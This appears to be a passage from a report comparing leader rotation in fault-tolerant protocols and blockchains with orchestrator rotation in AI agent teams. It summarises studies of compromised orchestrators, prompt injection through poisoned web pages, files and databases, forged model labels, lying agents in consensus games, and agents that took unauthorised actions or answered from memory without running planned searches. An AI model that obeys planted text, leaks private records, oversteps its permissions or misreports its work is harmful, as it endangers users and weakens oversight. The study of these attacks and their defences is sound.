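A fixed rota keeps giving turns to servers that have crashed. In *Be Aware of Your Leaders*, Cohen, Gelashvili and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting slowdown in a version of HotStuff with ten servers. When three of them crashed, throughput fell more than thirtyfold, because the others waited five seconds for each missing leader and so lost at least 15 seconds in every full rotation.

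Their remedy, Carousel, chooses the next leader from servers that have recently done something useful. The steps are short:

1. Each server checks whether it has a finalised batch from the previous round. If it hasn't, it uses the ordinary rota.
2. If it has, it lists the servers whose signatures approved that batch. There are at least 2*f* + 1 of them, and they were all working recently.
3. It removes the last *f* different servers whose batches became final, so that a dishonest group can't keep the role to itself.
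4. It picks one of the remaining servers by a fixed rule.

In a group of seven, at least five servers sign and at most two of those drop out, which leaves three or more candidates.

With three of the ten servers down, Carousel handled about 20 times as many transactions as the plain rota, with about a fifth of the delay. It also more than doubled throughput in a group of 50 healthy servers, because distant, slower servers led less often. With ten healthy servers, it made no difference. Carousel took fewer than 200 lines of code to add and required no extra messages. The developers of DiemBFT, a HotStuff-based protocol already in use, adopted it.

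Carousel's guarantee against dishonest servers is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues prove that at least one honest batch becomes final in every 5*f* + 2 rounds. For a group of seven, that means at least one honest batch every 12 rounds, whereas a plain rota gives honest servers five of every seven turns. The experiments included only crashes, so they don't show how close to this limit a real attack could get.

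That choice reflects the most common failures. *Shoal* (2023) describes slow or crashed leaders as much more frequent than Byzantine ones, and favours servers with a good record of recent activity. *HammerHead* (2023) scores servers by how often they vote for leaders' proposals, so a dishonest server that withholds its votes from honest leaders lowers its own chance of leading. Work on dishonest candidates continues in *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* (2025), which notes that Carousel focuses mainly on crashes and proposes a general definition of what a reputation system should guarantee in any protocol.

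A record of activity can't show whether a server is honest, because a dishonest server can sign promptly and never miss a turn before the one on which it misbehaves. The refund team could still have ordinary software keep a record and use it to skip agents whose sessions have died. It would be less wise to let a good record replace the checks on what an orchestrator merges.

### Profit in a twelve-second term

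Leaders on public blockchains can profit from misusing even a very short term. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and draws a different proposer for each one. The proposer decides which waiting transactions go into its block and in what order. It can make money from that order, and traders call the proceeds maximal extractable value (MEV).

Suppose a customer places a large order to buy a token, which will push up the price. A proposer that sees the order can buy the token first, let the customer buy at the higher price, and sell straight afterwards. All three trades are valid, so the other participants accept the block after checking signatures and balances.

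Rotation barely affects this attack, because it needs only one block. If every proposer is willing to do it, customers lose about as much as they would to a single permanent proposer, and the profits are spread among more people. In practice, many proposers sell the right to arrange transactions to specialist builders, and by 2024 a handful of builders were producing most of Ethereum's blocks. These builders held much of the power even though the official role of proposer rotated every 12 seconds. The same could happen in an agent team if every new orchestrator relied on one worker to draft its plans.

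Rotation does much more against censorship. Suppose 30% of proposers refuse to include a transaction. The chance that it misses five slots in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so it will almost certainly get through within a minute. A permanent proposer could block it forever. But this calculation assumes that honest proposers' blocks survive. Niu and colleagues found that in chained protocols they may not, and that small details of how servers vote and link blocks together can greatly affect how much influence honest leaders have. They recommend changing those details because rotation alone doesn't fix the problem.

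Ethereum's lottery also gives some power over the draw to the last participant to reveal its value. Each proposer adds a random value when it publishes its block, and the combined value at the end of a 32-slot period, called an epoch, determines who leads in the epoch after next. The proposer in the last slot can choose between two draws by publishing its block or skipping it, though it forfeits the block if it skips.

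Suppose one company holds 20% of the stake, the deposited money that determines the odds. It can expect 6.4 of the 32 slots in an epoch, but the number varies from draw to draw. If it owns the last slot, it can compare the two draws and skip its block whenever skipping would gain it at least two slots. This brings in about 0.84 extra blocks on average, after subtracting skipped blocks. It owns the last slot only a fifth of the time, so it gains an average of about 0.17 blocks per epoch, which raises its share from 20% to about 20.5%.

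Owning several slots at the end of an epoch would help more, because two slots give four possible draws and three give eight. But such runs are rarer, and skipping more blocks costs more. A company with 1% of the stake would gain almost nothing. The average also understates the danger if one slot is very valuable, because a company might give up several ordinary blocks to lead during a large trade.

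### What an orchestrator does differently

A database leader mainly puts clients' requests in order, and the clients can sign those requests. An orchestrator has to turn a shop's request, such as "let customers request refunds online", into a plan and briefs that the shop never wrote, so the shop's signature on the request wouldn't show whether the briefs are faithful to it. An orchestrator could pass speed tests like Aardvark's and Prime's while giving its workers the wrong job.

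Speed is harder to judge. Aardvark can compare one leader with the last because thousands of similar requests arrive every second, but the refund team might spend one hour on a simple web page and the next on a difficult database change. If the team rewarded orchestrators for the number of tasks they finished, they could raise their count by splitting easy work into tiny pieces. Running two orchestrators side by side, as RBFT does with its leaders, would give a fairer comparison because both would have the same job. But the team would have to do the planning twice, and someone would still have to decide which plan was better.

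Handovers between AI orchestrators probably take more work too. Clement and colleagues found that changing leaders takes about as much work as agreeing on one request, so it adds little if each leader handles 100 or more requests before the next change. If a new orchestrator needs ten minutes to read the code and notes, hourly handovers would take up a sixth of the team's planning time, compared with Aardvark's 3%.

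Prime's approach of giving the leader less power may carry over best. In the refund team, an orchestrator that controls the merge queue could merge its own change just before the security reviewer's stricter test takes effect. Each merge would pass the tests in force at the time, much as each of the proposer's trades is valid. Software could instead merge approved changes in the order they arrived and rerun the latest tests before each merge. The orchestrator then could not control the order, whichever agent held the role.

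## Experiments with a compromised orchestrator

Rotation limits how long a compromised orchestrator can use its power. How much this helps depends on how much more damage a compromised orchestrator does than a compromised worker, and on whether the harm ends when the orchestrator is replaced. In the most direct experiment so far, a compromised orchestrator with the final say achieved its goal every time. But attackers also often succeeded without compromising the orchestrator, by planting text where honest agents would read it.

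### One orchestrator and five debaters

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on both roles in a team of five debaters and an orchestrator. Every agent ran on GPT-4o unless the experiment called for another model. The orchestrator sends a question to the debaters. Each debater proposes an answer with reasons and evidence, reads the other four answers and revises its own. The orchestrator then reads the revised answers and decides what to return. Debaters can look things up, but only the orchestrator can change files or take actions such as making a payment.

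Liu and colleagues used 100 factual questions and measured how often an attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, leaving out questions the team got wrong without an attack. In one version of the attack, the compromised debaters all backed the same wrong answer. In another, each chose its own wrong answer, and in a third, each told different agents different things.

| Compromised debaters, out of five | Colluding on one wrong answer | Choosing wrong answers separately | Telling different agents different things |
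|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.5% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% | Not tested |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% | 5.7% |

Three colluders, a majority of the debaters, changed fewer than a third of the answers. Attackers who chose their wrong answers separately changed fewer, probably because they split their support among several answers. When three colluders all named *Avengers: Endgame* as the highest-grossing film, the two honest debaters became unsure, and the orchestrator picked that film because three agents agreed. When the attackers chose separately on the same question, all three eventually chose *Titanic*, but the orchestrator kept the right answer, *Avatar*, because the evidence for it was better.

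The advantage of colluding is based on few questions, since 28.3% and 11.3% are 15 and six questions out of 53. A lone attacker has nobody to collude with, so the two figures in the first row should be roughly equal, but one is double the other. Liu and colleagues note that the three kinds of attacker had different prompts and sent their messages differently, which may explain part of the gap.

At most 3.3% of honest debaters who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, and extra rounds of debate made little difference. Most of the damage therefore happened at the last step, when the orchestrator weighed the answers.

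When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator instead, it returned a wrong answer to every question. It also carried out an unauthorised action in every task when the attack called for one. Five honest debaters couldn't prevent this because the orchestrator could ignore them, as the experimenters had told it to do. They intended the test as a baseline for direct control. The attack's 100% success rate therefore mostly measures how much power this design gives the orchestrator. If software had released an answer only when three debaters backed it, that rate would probably have been much lower.

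These results allow a rough estimate of how rotation would affect the error rate. Suppose one of the six agents is compromised and all six take turns as orchestrator. The compromised agent leads a sixth of the time, and all answers are wrong when it does. The rest of the time it is a lone debater and makes 14.8% of answers wrong. Overall, 29% of answers are wrong (1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 14.8%). As before, a single orchestrator picked at random gives the same average. Keeping the compromised agent out of the role would halve the figure, but the team would need to know which agent was compromised.

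Newer models are much better at resisting bad debaters. Against three colluders, the share of spoiled answers fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues didn't test a compromised orchestrator on the newer models. If a compromised orchestrator remains as effective against them, most of the errors that a single compromised agent can cause will come from its turns as orchestrator.

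The gap between the roles was much smaller for actions than for answers. When three compromised debaters asked the team to read a forbidden file, it took an unauthorised action in 100% of tasks. When they asked for a forbidden change, it did so in 96%. The debaters had no permission to change anything, but they could get the orchestrator to use its own permission. Attackers who told different agents different things changed the fewest answers but caused the most unauthorised actions, in 74% of tasks compared with 49% for colluders. Some of these actions were trivial. In the film example, the orchestrator gave the right answer but also saved its findings in a file that nobody had asked for.

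### Do hierarchies withstand faulty members?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, recommend putting one agent above the others. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, agents pass work down a chain; in a flat team, they discuss it as equals; in a hierarchy, a higher-level agent is placed over the rest. The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Average performance across coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams.

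In both hierarchies, however, the faulty agent was a worker. The experiment shows that a sound agent at the top can catch a worker's mistakes, but not what happens when the top agent is faulty. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent seeing several answers to the same problem. The refund team's orchestrator usually can't compare answers this way, because only one worker writes the refund logic and only one changes the database.

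In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues made the instructor agent faulty instead of a worker. One team scored 25.3 percent on a set of coding problems with a faulty instructor and 29.3 percent with a faulty worker, and another scored 22.0 and 26.8 percent. The faulty instructor did more damage in both teams, but by only about seven or eight problems out of 164. The gap in *MADBench* is far larger, partly because its orchestrator had orders to override everyone, while Huang and colleagues told their faulty agents to make errors that the others wouldn't notice.

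Hierarchies did badly in a newer study of a different fault. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in an experiment with more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchies. Nearly all of this advantage came from the last stage, where agents pass their evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In flat teams, the evidence could often arrive by another route. Switching to a flat structure rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

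The two studies disagree less than their rankings suggest. Huang and colleagues' hierarchies did well because the top agent had several sources to compare, while Zhou and colleagues' did badly because the top agent had only one. Many real orchestrators are vulnerable by that standard. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that the orchestrator accepted a result without cross-checking it in 53.1% of recorded runs. This category is loose, since the paper's example is an orchestrator that planned four searches but ran none and answered from memory.

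Adding checks can greatly reduce the harm from a faulty agent without replacing it. In one of Huang and colleagues' linear teams, a faulty programmer cut the score on coding problems from 76.2 to 43.3. When the researchers told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to correct messages, the score rose to 75.0.

### Honest orchestrators and poisoned documents

An attacker can make a team of agents do harm without controlling any of them, if the team reads something the attacker wrote. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov gave an early demonstration in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025). They tested three popular frameworks for building agent teams, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, without compromising any agent. A malicious web page got the teams to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, and the attack succeeded every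 time against some combinations of model and orchestrator. The orchestrator trusted its workers' reports about the page and acted on them. Some teams ran harmful code even after a worker had refused to help.

In one of the AutoGen set-ups, agents took turns in a fixed order without a central orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues found that every arrangement they evaluated was vulnerable. The agents passed on only the turn to act, not an orchestrator's powers, so this is only a partial test of rotation. But each agent could see part of what the others had done, so the attacker's influence could outlast any one agent's turn.

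In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied a company assistant whose orchestrator directs two workers, one that searches a staff database and one that sends emails. The attacker can write to the public part of the database but can't see the private part. When an employee with access to both parts asks an ordinary question, text planted by the attacker can lead the agents to email private records to the attacker. Of five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in the main set-up. GPT-4.1 mini leaked once every four to nine questions on average, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. Even at one leak every 500 questions, a company of 100 people who each asked one question a day could expect a leak within five days.

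Naik and colleagues also mixed the strongest and weakest models, which shows how much a better orchestrator can achieve by itself:

| Orchestrator | Workers | Average number of questions per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 or more; no leaks in four of six settings |

Replacing the orchestrator helped a little, while replacing the workers stopped most of the leaks. The weak database worker had reworded the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the strong orchestrator received nothing that looked suspicious. If the refund team's weak point is the worker that reads customer complaints, rotating the orchestrator does not replace that worker.

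Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared the routes an attack can take through a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 attempts at each:

| Route | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's own input | 19% |
| Documents and other material that tools return | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Spreading through the orchestrator's routing, merging or stopping decisions | 28% |

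Paul and Nandy judged attacks that spread through the orchestrator to be the most harmful, because they let one compromised agent affect the whole team, although they weren't the most likely to succeed. The orchestrator was a target in at least eight of the 14 kinds of attack. The success rates are probably too high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 and reported the worst of three results.

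*MADBench* includes a case in which extra agents made a poisoned file more dangerous. A user asked the team to update an address using a file, and text planted in that file directed the agents to an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill but changed only the address. In the team, two of the five debaters at first recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying it, and the orchestrator did. Rotating the orchestrator role to any of those five debaters would therefore have been a poor safeguard.

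### Trusting an agent by its name

If shared files can mislead any orchestrator, a team might at least give the role to an agent with a good reputation. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, where an orchestrator decides which workers to trust. Each orchestrator could consult four workers, one of which had a risky goal. The experimenters controlled the label showing each worker's model or model family, so a worker could appear under a false name. They ran 1,890 tasks on 16 agent systems, including some with 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

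Even when another worker contradicted the risky one, orchestrators followed the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across the systems. When all four workers reported and at least one recommended something dangerous, a safer recommendation was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The orchestrators obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were accurate and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in the paired examples they describe, the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain all of it.

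Verifying the labels didn't solve the problem. In tests with one orchestrator model, verified identities raised the final harm score in all three software set-ups, for example from 17.6 to 24.1. An agent with a verified identity may still have just read a poisoned document. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, though final harm still rose slightly in two of the three set-ups.

This is a warning for teams that elect their orchestrator. If the refund team's agents vote for a well-known model family, an attacker can win the role by forging that family's label or compromising a real member. The evidence is indirect because Mao and colleagues tested orchestrators choosing workers, not the reverse. Still, the team could easily remove names from the ballot and have the agents judge sample plans instead.

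Choosing reviewers from different model families may matter more than choosing them by reputation. Orchestrators still preferred the risky advice in 24.0% of cases when the correction came from a worker in the same model family as the risky one, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. Risk spread less often when the orchestrator changed course before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it did so afterwards (56.5%). A new orchestrator that takes over after a harmful merge may therefore be too late to stop the risk from spreading.

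### What the next orchestrator inherits

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides faults into those inside one agent, such as bad planning or lost memory, and those between agents, such as contradictory instructions that every agent receives. The usefulness of rotation depends on whether the next orchestrator receives the fault too.

| Fault | Does a new orchestrator escape it? |
|---|---|
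| A malicious instruction in one orchestrator's private prompt | Yes, if its successor has a clean prompt |
| Planted text in a shared file or database | No, if its successor reads the same text |
| A worker that rewords planted text so that it looks harmless | No, because the worker stays |
| A false label in the list of agents | No, if its successor uses the same list |
| Evidence lost on the way to the orchestrator | Only if another route still works |

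Honest mistakes can also carry over. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents that work on long tasks, describes an experiment in which wrong earlier results in a model's history lowered its later accuracy. It also warns that a careless summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". A more capable successor won't necessarily catch these errors, as Jia and colleagues found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly.

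Rotation can help an attacker whose text stays in the shared files. Suppose each orchestrator that reads the text has a 28% chance of being compromised, the rate that Paul and Nandy measured for attacks spreading through the orchestrator. If the agents react independently, the chance that at least one of three successive orchestrators is compromised is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. After seven orchestrators it is 90%. If all seven react the same way, as copies of one model might, the chance stays at 28%, but rotation gives no protection either.

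Paul and Nandy got much better results by changing what reached the agents. They signed messages and recorded where each one came from, filtered text passing between agents, limited each agent's tools to its role, and monitored the team for unusual traffic. These measures cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% without replacing the orchestrator. Filtering was the most effective defence against planted documents, cutting their success rate from 43% to 9.5%. Monitoring was the most effective against attacks that spread through the orchestrator, cutting their success rate from 28% to 4.5%. However, they used a fixed set of attacks and warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences may succeed more often.

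## Experiments in which language-model agents try to reach agreement

Agents that elect their orchestrator, or vote on what it merges, need to reach agreement. In Raft and PBFT, ordinary code casts and counts the votes. Language-model agents that try to agree by exchanging messages in plain language have often failed in experiments, even when every agent was honest. They do better when ordinary code handles part of the process. Some voting rules designed for language models also let a single lying agent override an honest majority.

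### Electing a leader by conversation

In the leader-election task in *AgentsNet*, exactly one agent must end up claiming the role of leader. A team without a rota would face a similar task. The researchers placed 4, 8 or 16 copies of one model in a network where each agent could message only its neighbours. The agents had enough rounds for information to pass between any two of them.

The agents could choose a leader every time by passing on every name they hear and picking the one that comes first in the alphabet. But they had to settle on a method themselves, within the same limited number of rounds. In a second task, they only had to agree on a value, either 0 or 1.

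| Model | Groups that elected one leader | Groups that agreed on 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 69% |

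Elections were probably harder because they require exactly one agent to answer differently, and copies of one model tend to do the same thing. This tendency helps when all the agents must give the same answer.

Scores generally fell as the networks grew. In a separate test with 20 to 100 agents, the success rate declined steadily and was close to zero on every task at 100. That test used only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already far from the best at elections in small groups. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The refund team also has only seven agents, but even a 96% success rate means that one election in 25 produces no leader or several. Two agents both acting as orchestrator could send the workers conflicting briefs. Using a few lines of code to pick the next orchestrator from a list would avoid this.

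The transcripts from all the tasks show some of the causes. Some agents agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and others followed a method without telling their neighbours what it was. Agents also tended to believe what they were told. In one group of four, three agents had worked out that everyone was connected to everyone else. The fourth then announced that it was the only link between them, and two of the three believed it. Every agent in these tests was supposed to be cooperating, so a deliberate liar might do much more damage.

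### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave agents an even simpler job. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. Each round, the agents tell each other which number they now propose and why, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number. Without saboteurs, a program could finish in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

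In 600 runs without saboteurs, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Merely warning the agents that saboteurs might be present also made them do worse. Qwen3-14B succeeded 59.1% of the time with the warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long to agree with the warning.

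Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents. Even one saboteur made success much rarer. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time (a loss of liveness, in protocol theory) and seldom settled on a wrong result (a loss of safety). Running out of time would suit an attacker who only wanted to delay the refund team's project.

The rules of the game may explain some of the stalling. With four saboteurs among 12 agents, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. The instructions also included a statement that honest agents could win only if "ALL agents" proposed the same value, which a saboteur can always prevent. But the saboteurs were weaker than the ones PBFT can handle, because they had to send the same message to everyone.

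In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They then added a filter, based on research from the 1980s, that removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. To guard against up to two saboteurs, the filter removes the two highest and two lowest proposals.

The refund team could use this filter instead of a median to set the amount above which a refund needs a human's approval. If the five honest agents propose $40, $45, $50, $55 and $60, and the two dishonest ones propose $0 and $10,000, removing the two lowest and two highest proposals leaves $45, $50 and $55. As with the median, two dishonest agents can't push the result outside the honest range.

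In one set of ten runs with two saboteurs, the agents agreed once without the filter and every time with it. Without the filter, groups with six saboteurs never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also helped when every agent was honest, raising success from 60% to 100% in another set of ten runs, so some of the failures came from the model's difficulty in settling on one of many numbers.

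The saboteurs had orders to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and they didn't know the filter was there. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. Like the median, the filter works only on values that software can put in order, so it can't be used on written plans.

Both number games used models far weaker than those teams use for serious work in late 2026, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often the refund team would stall. Most tests with stronger models have used questions with right answers, and in those tests the choice of voting rule has had a large effect.

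### Giving some agents more votes

Equal votes seem wasteful if some agents are much better than others. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, therefore give each model a weight based on the quality of its past answers and how trustworthy it seems. The model that receives a user's question becomes the leader for that question, so the role moves between models without an election.

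The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other models. Each writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it rates its own higher. If the votes in favour carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, including the leader's own, the leader sends out a proof of the result. The others check the proof and confirm it in a second vote, much as replicas do in HotStuff. The leader can then adjust the other models' weights for the next round.

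With weighted votes, the quorum calculation depends on how much weight the dishonest agents hold. Suppose the refund team's two dishonest agents behave well until each has 20% of the weight, leaving 60% for the five honest ones. The honest agents can no longer pass a plan without them, because that takes just over two-thirds of the weight. If the dishonest pair also votes for both of two conflicting plans, the votes add up to 60 + 40 + 40, or 140% of the total weight. Accepting both plans takes just over 133%, so both could pass. With equal votes, the same pair would hold 29%, and the total would be 129%, too little to pass both.

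Letting the leader set the weights is also risky, because a dishonest leader could favour its accomplices. Luo and colleagues don't test this. They drew the trust scores from assumed probability distributions and measured security by how often the leader's answer won the vote, which doesn't show how often the group would reject a bad answer.

Combining models did improve the answers. Fifteen volunteers rated the weighted group's answers 20.5% higher on average than a single model's, and 8.8% higher than those of a group without the voting protocol. In a test with 20 traffic accidents, the instructions the group chose scored 92 out of 100, while those of individual models averaged between 86 and 88. These results measure answer quality and provide little evidence about what happens when an agent with a good record turns dishonest.

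Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, base the weights on confidence instead. In one version, each agent states its confidence in its answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, a small statistical model estimates this confidence from the agent's internal activity. An agent that sees a more confident neighbour adopts that neighbour's answer. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

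In groups where six of the seven agents were "Byzantine" and every agent could talk to every other, all seven ended with the right answer to every mathematics and safety assessment question when they used the second version. With the first version, only 30% of the agents' final answers to the safety questions were right.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a group can tolerate only a limited number of liars, because the six agents were trying to answer correctly. They ran a slightly older model and often failed. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions for each task and chose questions that separated strong models from weak ones. Under their rule, a liar could win by claiming to be certain, since one agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 beats six honest agents that report 0.95.

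### Scoring every answer

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* proposes DecentLLMs, a design without a leader. Several workers answer the same question at the same time. A separate group of evaluators then rates every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or ignores the question. The evaluators exchange their ratings, combine them by a fixed formula, and choose the answer with the highest total.

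The formula is the geometric median. Each rating consists of five numbers, which define a point in five-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. If each rating were a single number, the geometric median would be the ordinary median. A few extreme ratings can shift an average a lot, but they affect the geometric median much less as long as most evaluators are honest and roughly agree.

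In one example from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, eight honest evaluators rated ten answers, one of which came from a saboteur. The researchers then added dishonest evaluators who gave the saboteur 100 points and everyone else zero. With six dishonest evaluators, a plain average would have given the saboteur's answer 55.8 points and the best honest answer 50.7. The geometric median still picked a correct answer and failed only when a seventh dishonest evaluator joined. The honest evaluators were not very reliable. With one dishonest evaluator present, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6.

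DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers compare this with 64 for a leader-based design that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority, but they didn't run those designs. They assumed that the leader's answer was the worst one that could still win enough votes. With nine workers, for example, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. If leaders were chosen at random and everyone voted honestly, the first leader to win two-thirds of the votes would be equally likely to have any of the four best answers. The real advantage of DecentLLMs is therefore probably smaller than the difference between these scores.

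The comparison of delays has a similar problem. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were dishonest, while the simulated leader-based designs took longer with each dishonest leader. The researchers assumed the worst order, in which every dishonest agent leads before any honest one. In the refund team, that order wastes two turns before an honest orchestrator leads. If the two dishonest agents have random places on the rota, the team wastes a third of a turn on average.

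A leaderless vote could still help with the refund project's plan. Three agents could each draft a plan and the other four could score the drafts, so that no single agent decided which plan the team considered. But the vote only selects one of the finished drafts, so a person or program would still have to assign the tasks in the winning plan and merge the results.

### Letting each agent judge for itself

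*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) criticises all three designs. Luo and colleagues' protocol can lose a lot of time if several dishonest leaders come in a row. DecentLLMs needs evaluators to give similar scores, and every evaluator has to hear from every worker. Zheng and colleagues' rule relies on agents to report their own confidence honestly.

Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, has no leader and no separate evaluators:

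1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
4. Among the answers it scored lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a fixed number.
5. It revises its answer after reading the rest, and the agents repeat the process from step 2.

The network needs enough connections for information to keep spreading after every agent discards some of its messages. In the experiments, each of seven agents discarded up to three answers per round for six rounds.

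Lee and colleagues compared their method with Zheng and colleagues' rule in groups where dishonest agents gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the first three rows of the table, each group had four strong agents, two weaker honest agents and one dishonest agent. In the last row, the group had four strong agents and three dishonest ones. The figures show the share of the strong agents' answers that were right before and after a discussion in which every agent could talk to every other.

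| Questions | Strong model | Confidence-weighted rule | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

A single lying agent was enough to make the confidence-weighted rule fail, and using a much stronger model did not prevent this. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every problem before the discussion began, but under that rule its agents abandoned their correct answers for wrong ones stated with more confidence.

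The last row also shows that discussion can make results worse. All four honest agents started with the right answer, and four is a majority of seven, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. With discussion, even Self-Anchored Consensus fell to 93%. Discussion helped when the agents had more to learn from each other. On 500 mathematics problems with small models, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%.

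The comparison favours Self-Anchored Consensus, because the attack exploits a known weakness of its rival. An attacker could instead write a wrong answer that looks convincing, or hide instructions in it for the scoring model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack and groups of at most nine agents. They also warn that an overconfident agent may throw away correct answers and stay wrong.

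The method also requires many model calls. By their formula, a group of *n* agents makes *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls over *T* rounds. Seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds to answer one question, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once and software counts the answers.

### A leader that only collects answers

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Aegean, a protocol that keeps the leader but leaves it very little to decide. The models do the reasoning, while ordinary code runs the elections, tracks the answers and decides when to stop.

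Elections work much as in Raft. The leader sends the question to every agent and waits for answers from a majority. It then sends those answers, with the reasoning behind them, to every agent. The agents revise their answers, and the leader again collects answers from a majority and passes them on. The code accepts an answer once enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row, by default two of three agents for two rounds.

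The second round matters because agents can change their answers. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two agents answer 17 to a number puzzle and a third correctly answers 13. A simple majority vote would accept 17. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one of the two switches, giving 13 the majority. The code then restarts its count and accepts 13 only if that answer keeps its majority in the next round. On a set of school mathematics problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, and waiting for a second round raised this to about 98%. Waiting for a third or fourth round took longer and did not improve accuracy further.

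Aegean also saves time because the code can cancel slow agents once their answers can't change the result. With commercial models, it took an average of 8 seconds on the school problems, compared with 49 seconds for a system that waited for every agent in every round. On harder mathematical olympiad problems, Aegean took 199 seconds and the other system took 544. Across all the tests, its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's.

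Replacing a leader is easy in this design. The new leader asks a majority of the agents for the latest set of answers they have stored, takes the most recent one and continues from there. As in Raft, any two majorities overlap, so the last accepted answer can't disappear. The leader has no plan or private notes to hand over. The refund team's orchestrator has both, so its handovers would be harder.

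Aegean protects against agents that crash, but Ruan and colleagues assume that no agent lies. With the default settings, one lying agent and one honest agent that mistakenly gives the same wrong answer can make Aegean accept it if both stick to it for two rounds.

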